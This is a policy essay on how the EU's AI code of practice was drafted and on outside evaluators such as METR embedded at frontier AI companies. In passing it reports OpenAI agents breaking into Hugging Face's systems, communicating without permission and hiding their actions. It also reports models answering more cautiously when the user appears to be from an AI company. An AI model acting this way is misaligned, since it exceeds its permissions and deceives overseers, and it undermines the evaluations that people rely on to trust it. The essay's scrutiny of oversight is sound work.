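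The Commission replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, in which it described the workshops as an addition to the meetings that everyone could attend.

It could have made a better defence by pointing out that the Act itself mentions developers first, that they have to carry out the code, and that they know things about their models that the chairs needed to learn. These are good reasons to meet developers separately, but they don't explain why other participants would have to go without the minutes.

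The difference in access could be large. If 350 organisations shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would have about 20 seconds. In a two-hour workshop, 30 developers would have four minutes each, and they could also attend the general meeting. Written comments were open to all, but a company with a policy department can answer a long draft in two weeks more easily than a charity with one person following the subject. Earlier research on American rulemaking found a similar imbalance in who uses open procedures.

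The investigators' most specific evidence is that Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers that argued, in identical words, for moving large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list. The third draft made that change and also softened the rules on copyright. For instance, developers buying a dataset would no longer have to carry out "copyright due diligence", but only make reasonable efforts to get adequate information.

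The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already divided risks into compulsory and optional ones, so the investigation overstates the change by attributing this division to the second draft. The second draft slightly strengthened the optional category by requiring developers to consider those risks.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies as paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking their objection to the European Ombudsman. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict. The consultants mostly organised meetings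 and communications, but sources said they also wrote summaries of comments for the drafters, which could have left things out.

Late in the process, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

### The companies' complaint

Companies thought the process leaned the other way. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, called the draft "overly prescriptive" and described the working groups as led by "members of civil society". That description was loose, since most of the chairs were academics, but the worry behind it is reasonable because a ban on financial interests doesn't remove a chair's opinions.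 Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, is one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

Meta, Google and Microsoft argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, called the final version a "disproportionate burden". The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations and only helps developers meet existing ones.

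If the Act requires developers to evaluate their models and the code specifies when and how, the code has added detail, though developers remain free to comply in another way. However, companies that do not sign the code may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, repeating that it went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of systemic risks, and objected to the copyright rules as overreach.

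Because developers could refuse to sign the code, they had a kind of influence that no other participant had. Suppose a strict code would cut the risk from each signatory's models by 60%, but only half the developers would sign it. A milder code would cut that risk by 40%, and all of them would sign. If every developer's models are equally risky and those who don't sign do nothing, the strict code cuts total risk by 30% and the milder one by 40%. Chairs who cared only about safety would choose the milder code, so developers could get it without more seats or better arguments than anyone else.

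The Act also binds companies that don't sign, so the real threat was weaker than this. It still mattered. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but the code didn't need its signature.

### What the code is used for

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

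The Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. Officials checking OpenAI, which signed, can start from the four risks the code requires signatories to assess, whereas Meta, which did not, has to persuade them that its own method satisfies the Act. The voluntary code's list of risks has thus become the normal starting point for enforcing a binding law.

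The AI Office saw the difficulty early. In a note in the second draft, it suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing whether or not a company signs the code.

Outsiders will struggle to check whether officials treat signatories and non-signatories equally, because developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and only sometimes have to publish a summary. The AI Office could help by publishing how many inquiries it opens into each group and which risks they concern.

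### Technical standards

The drafters intended the code to serve until Europe has a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. A company that follows such a standard, unlike one that only signs the code, gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must assume it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise.

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are already writing standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act requires that the risk left over after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. A committee might decide that a hiring system passes if its error rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. A system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women would then pass. Out of 10,000 qualified women, it would reject 400 more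 than it would at the men's rate. Engineers can measure this gap, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether it is acceptable.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in these committees, which had little experience of fundamental rights. National standards bodies vote, while European consumer groups and trade unions can take part but not vote. In this respect the process is less open than the drafting of the code, where nobody outside the group of chairs had a vote.

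There are some checks. The Commission decides whether a standard is good enough to carry the presumption, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to harmonised standards. The Commission could also decide questions such as the five-point limit itself and leave the committees to work out how to measure the gap.

### Whether the companies captured the code

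Carpenter and Moss's standard first requires an account of the public interest that others could reject. The Act offers one, because its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act relied on that mention in March 2025, when they expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were watering it down, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). But the definition covers only risks specific to advanced models, so the chairs have a defensible reason for leaving discrimination out.

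The second condition is a shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. The third draft moved towards what Google and Microsoft wanted on discrimination and copyright. Whether it also moved away from the public interest depends on which part of the definition one stresses. The final code partly reversed the draft's shift.

The evidence for the third condition, intent and effective action, is better than in most disputes of this kind. The lobbying papers show what the companies wanted, and the change came soon after. But the change may have had other causes. In February 2025 the commissioner responsible for technology had promised that the code would create no "extra burden", and the chairs may have believed the reason they gave. The US government's letter against the code can't explain the change, since it became public in late April, more than a month after the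 third draft.

The evidence shows that developers had better access to the drafters and got a change they had asked for, but it doesn't prove capture. The workshop minutes and a list of who requested each change, and when, would show whether the chairs had decided to drop discrimination before the companies asked them to.

### The five questions

Every admitted participant could comment on every draft, so the written procedure was neutral between them, but the meetings favoured developers. People outside the EU had little say unless they were experts or worked for a company that did business there.

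The Act did not specify which risks were systemic. The chairs first decided this with the AI Office's help, then left part of the decision to developers, who judge whether their own models pose a systemic risk of discrimination.

Developers gained flexibility over discrimination and copyright, and signatories gained a predictable way to comply. People most worried about weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control also benefited, because every version required developers to address those risks. The companies accepted demanding work on the risks that many safety researchers consider the gravest, so the code was not simply a victory for industry.

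The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so it can regularly reconsider the list. Before the next draft, it could give civil society groups as many workshops as it gives developers, publish the minutes of both within a week, and explain each change alongside the comments for and against it. Equal access wouldn't remove the developers' power to refuse to sign. To do that, the Commission would need to be willing to use its power to write common rules, so that a company that refused to sign a code could expect binding rules instead.

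## Outside evaluators for frontier AI companies

Under the European code, developers report mainly to officials. Some American companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and report their findings to the public. The companies choose these evaluators, and much of the debate about the evaluators' neutrality is over what else the companies control.

### Evaluators inside the company

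On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wanted evaluators to verify that a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended, including during training.

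Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

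CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

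METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its first-tier reviews don't meet that standard, because the company can block their publication. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

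OpenAI had not announced its evaluators when it said on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with them.

### The White House accord and the bills

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

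Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. Avani Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. One company could hire a firm that spends six months examining its training records, another could give the consultants who designed its safeguards a week, and both could say they had kept the same promise.

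The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with a state agency, which publishes their details and takes reports of misconduct. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose to seek certification, which would give them some protection against lawsuits. The attorney general could withdraw the designation from a body that had lost its independence from the industry. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028.

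The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article's questions for the next Congress include who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

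| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who vouches for the evaluator | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's third tier | Anthropic | Anthropic | The public, after any redactions |
| White House accord | Each company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Usually the company | The state lists auditors | The company |
| SB 813 (as introduced) | The developer, from designated bodies | The attorney general | The developer, with an annual report to the state |

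A register lets customers see who an auditor is, but designation also requires an official to decide that the auditor is good enough. This requirement makes bad auditors easier to exclude, and it gives the official some power over what auditors say.

Under the two voluntary arrangements, the company can presumably also dismiss its evaluator. Anthropic describes the access as permanent, but it made that promise on its own and could withdraw it. A company might also be able to end an embarrassing relationship by letting a contract expire.

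### METR's money and terms

METR's role used to be much smaller. According to an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, companies had given it non-public access and computing credits for informal tests, but it had no formal arrangement to oversee them. METR has since grown quickly, and reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a developer can't punish a critical report by cutting the fee. Anthropic's own condition of independence rules out, for example, evaluators who own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Donors could still create a conflict of interest if they own large stakes in AI companies, so an outsider would want to know who they are and what they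 own.

But METR can't do this work without access that only the companies can give. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms on which several developers let it study them. Any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Each could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval.

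The right to withdraw could bias such a study even if METR had full control over the text. Suppose five companies take part, and METR puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 10% for four of them and 40% for the fifth, an average of 16%. If the fifth withdraws, the published average falls to 10%, and readers learn nothing about the company that worried METR most. Publishing the list of participants at the start would at least let readers see who had left.

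OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had communicated with each other without permission and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, before the findings came out, METR had published the questions it thought investigators should ask in such a case and the access they might need. This is useful evidence of independence because readers can compare the finished report with those questions. The investigators still needed OpenAI's permission to see the records.

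METR seems willing to publish criticism of the companies it evaluates. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR its highest level of access anyway.

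### Control of the findings

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Under its final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

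A company can have good reasons to reserve the right to redact. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, goes too far when he tells Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company that does so has "already lost the game in terms of safety". A complete account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and an evaluator's own security can fail. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

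Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, makes a better objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but a finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. If a new design let a model reason in a form that people can't read, that would be a detail of its architecture, which is off limits to METR, and also one of the most important things for a safety evaluator to know.

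METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is an example of this trade-off. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many matched his. But he conceded that "we redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies to speed up too.

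His second reason is a fair safety argument. The report was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome news of faster progress. So the report is an imperfect test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish a finding that seriously hurt it.

An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests having an independent reviewer with security expertise settle disputed redactions. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement. This seems better than letting the company or the evaluator decide, since a company has reasons to remove too much and an evaluator may not recognise a trade secret.

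### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

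OpenAI said an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

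Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was part of the dispute, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. Outsiders can't settle that question without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets.

Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make its staff reluctant to talk, and evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Chiodo says an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator would help both sides. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this by letting staff share everything outside a few named categories.

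On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Other evaluators are trying to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard for minimum operating conditions in December 2025. In September 2026 it published an open letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, with more than 200 signatures, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

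Evaluators benefit from generous access, so a company shouldn't have to accept every condition they propose. But common terms do address a weakness of letting companies choose their evaluators. If one evaluator insists on publishing its findings and a rival doesn't, a nervous company can hire the rival, unless every credible evaluator makes the same demand.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest precedent for these arrangements is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta designed the board to survive disagreements with the company. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the board's members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content.

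Meta appointed the Oversight Board's first trustees and chose its first four co-chairs, who then helped select the other members. But Meta cannot fire a member whose ruling it dislikes, whereas an AI company can probably end its arrangement with an evaluator at any time.

Meta must obey the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. When the board recommends a change of policy, Meta only has to reply publicly, so it can restore a photograph on the board's orders and still keep the rule that led to the removal.

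In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Its Oversight Board could not stop either change. That April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights. The board still decided cases, and ordered Meta to remove three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain. Meta had bypassed the board without replacing any of its members, much as politicians bypassed California's redistricting commission.

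Zalnieriute could cite this episode to support her view that Facebook created the board mainly to look responsible. But the board's binding rulings changed what people could see, and a board created only for show wouldn't have needed an irrevocable trust. The trust protected the members' independence but gave them no control over the rules they applied.

Embedded evaluators are open to the same manoeuvre, because their main job is to check whether a company does what it claims. Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its newest model reaches 25%. If the developer raises the limit to 30%, an evaluator who checks only compliance has no violation to report. An evaluator who can publish freely could tell the public about the change but couldn't reverse it.

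### Dependence on the company

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory had met a limit when it hadn't, and the factories they audited also cut pollution.

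The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's intentions. Still, the result is stronger evidence for random assignment and common funding than any evidence available from AI governance.

METR avoids the simplest form of dependence by not charging the companies it evaluates, but working inside a company creates another. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly, as intentional, whereas a friendly office can influence an auditor without anyone intending it.

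Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. That precedent also supports the critics, because a 2009 review by David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, found that the New York Federal Reserve's staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised before the financial crisis. Those examiners had legal authority and the banks could not remove them, whereas METR has neither advantage.

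Employee-like access may bias test results as well as evaluators. Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator who tests a model only from a company account could therefore see better behaviour than the public will. Running the same tests under several identities would help reveal the difference.

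Keeping evaluators at a distance would limit their friendships with company staff, but they might then learn too little to be useful. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, drew on non-public material, and its finding on the pace of research relied on internal data and interviews. Rotating the evaluator's staff every year and having colleagues outside the building check their conclusions would preserve most of the access while limiting friendships. But if only one company gives an evaluator this much access, the evaluator still has a lot to lose by falling out with it, which is a reason to want several companies to offer the same terms.

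### Catastrophe as the measure of safety

An evaluator can be independent of AI companies and still share their view of what safety means. METR studies loss of control, SecureBio studies biological weapons, and the White House accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could pass all the tests in these areas without anyone having checked for discrimination or surveillance, even though none of this work was meant to rank those harms below catastrophe.

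Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, co-wrote a September 2026 paper on this problem. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. It also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", which are rules that keep smaller rivals out. If an audit costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

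The two warnings are connected, because large developers that already have teams testing for weapons and cyber-attack risks could easily meet a standard limited to those risks. But a company may also support such a standard because it fears its own models, so its support alone wouldn't prove capture.

Defenders of the narrow focus, like those of the British institute's remit, can reply that other bodies already deal with discrimination. A team of six can't examine everything, and it would be odd to ask biosecurity experts to audit hiring decisions. A shared fear of catastrophe hasn't made evaluators lenient either, since METR told Anthropic that the company had not made its case on catastrophic risk.

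This reply justifies what METR does, but it does not justify a public conclusion that a model is "safe" because METR found no catastrophic danger. Desai wants every report to state what the evaluator examined and what it left out, which would prevent some confusion. A legislature that made audits compulsory could go further and require separate evaluators for civil rights, with the same access and right to publish. Otherwise, the choice of evaluators would also determine which harms count, without anyone having argued for that decision.

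Bogen also stresses that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Even an evaluator that looks for the right harms can only report them unless someone else can require fixes or delay a release. Amodei (2026) begins to move in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on the speed of AI development.

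### A government that licenses evaluators

If the law required companies to use licensed evaluators, they could no longer simply hire the most lenient one. But whoever issues the licences could punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. The White House has already influenced which government testers get access to American models first, and a licensing office would give it similar power over private evaluators.

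Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal AI regulator would be a mistake because almost every federal agency answers to the president after the Supreme Court's June decision (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). He applies this objection to several plans, including a Senate proposal for an office that could block a model's release and a Treasury proposal for an industry regulator that would report to a Treasury official. Under each plan, final authority would rest with someone the president could fire.

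He proposes a system modelled on the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee to write those standards, and for 25 years it operated like a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but no power over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

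Gadinis wants a similar board to write requirements for frontier AI companies, and auditors to check that each company meets them. He thinks companies have already built most of the internal machinery and lack only an outsider to inspect it. In September he wrote that California had just "registered the inspectors" but that they had no written standard to inspect against.

A common standard would fix the weakness Desai found in the accord, because two auditors could no longer mean entirely different things by "audit." Separating the people who write the rules from the people who apply them would also limit how much either group could favor a friendly company. A president who disliked a standard would have no official to dismiss.

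During the financial crisis in October 2008, however, European governments pressed the international accounting board to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. The board quickly gave way and skipped its usual public consultation. Although governments couldn't dismiss its members, they could threaten to stop using its standards.

A standards board also doesn't make auditors independent. The United States had an independent accounting board when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a separate body to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audited. An AI standards board would need similar inspections and restrictions to support it, and the body that inspected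 the auditors would again raise the question of presidential control.

The club became independent partly because the SEC was strong enough to withhold its approval. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator today. Several governments might serve that role together, for example by agreeing to accept audits only from a board that met certain conditions. A state could also help, though a state attorney general who designates evaluators, as in SB 813, is a politician too. If there were several licensing authorities, an evaluator that lost one approval for political reasons could at least keep working under another.

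A board that started from existing company practice, as Gadinis suggests, would inherit the companies' emphasis on catastrophic risk. It could correct this by giving seats to people who study other harms, but the members would then have to agree on how much each harm counts. They would have to choose between preventing a rare disaster and preventing a common injustice, which no accounting rule requires.

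### The five questions

The arrangements are too new for complete answers, and some of those below are predictions:

| Question | What is already known | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Between whom was the rule neutral? | The accord asks the same of every company that signed, but gives people harmed by AI no say over the evaluators | Small developers will find compulsory audits harder to afford |
| What did it leave open? | The accord doesn't define independence or a good audit | The hardest disputes will be about redactions |
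| Who filled the gap? | Companies, by choosing evaluators and negotiating terms with them | Evaluators will gain influence if they keep to common conditions |
| Who gained? | METR gained access, and the public learned things that Anthropic had not published | Large developers will gain most if audits are expensive and cover only catastrophic risk |
| What could correct it? | METR can publicly dispute a redaction, but it can't require a company to change anything | A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a voluntary promise |

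The prediction about small developers depends on the thresholds legislators choose, and it could be wrong if legislators exempt small companies or subsidise their audits. The prediction about evaluators' influence could be wrong if a large consultancy enters the market on easier terms.

Congress could test a different arrangement without creating a regulator to approve each finding. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a lottery could assign them evaluators from a list approved by several public bodies. Each evaluator would serve a fixed term, and a company that wanted one removed would have to publish its reason and convince an outside party. This would limit companies' control over who evaluates them, how evaluators are paid and when they are dismissed, much as the Gujarat experiment did with factories.

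Assigning evaluators by lottery would sometimes send a weak one to a dangerous company, so the list of eligible evaluators would have to be short and the bodies approving them would have to be strict. A lottery would also end the arrangement that let METR learn about Anthropic over a year of reviews. Terms of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise between knowing a company well and keeping a distance from it.
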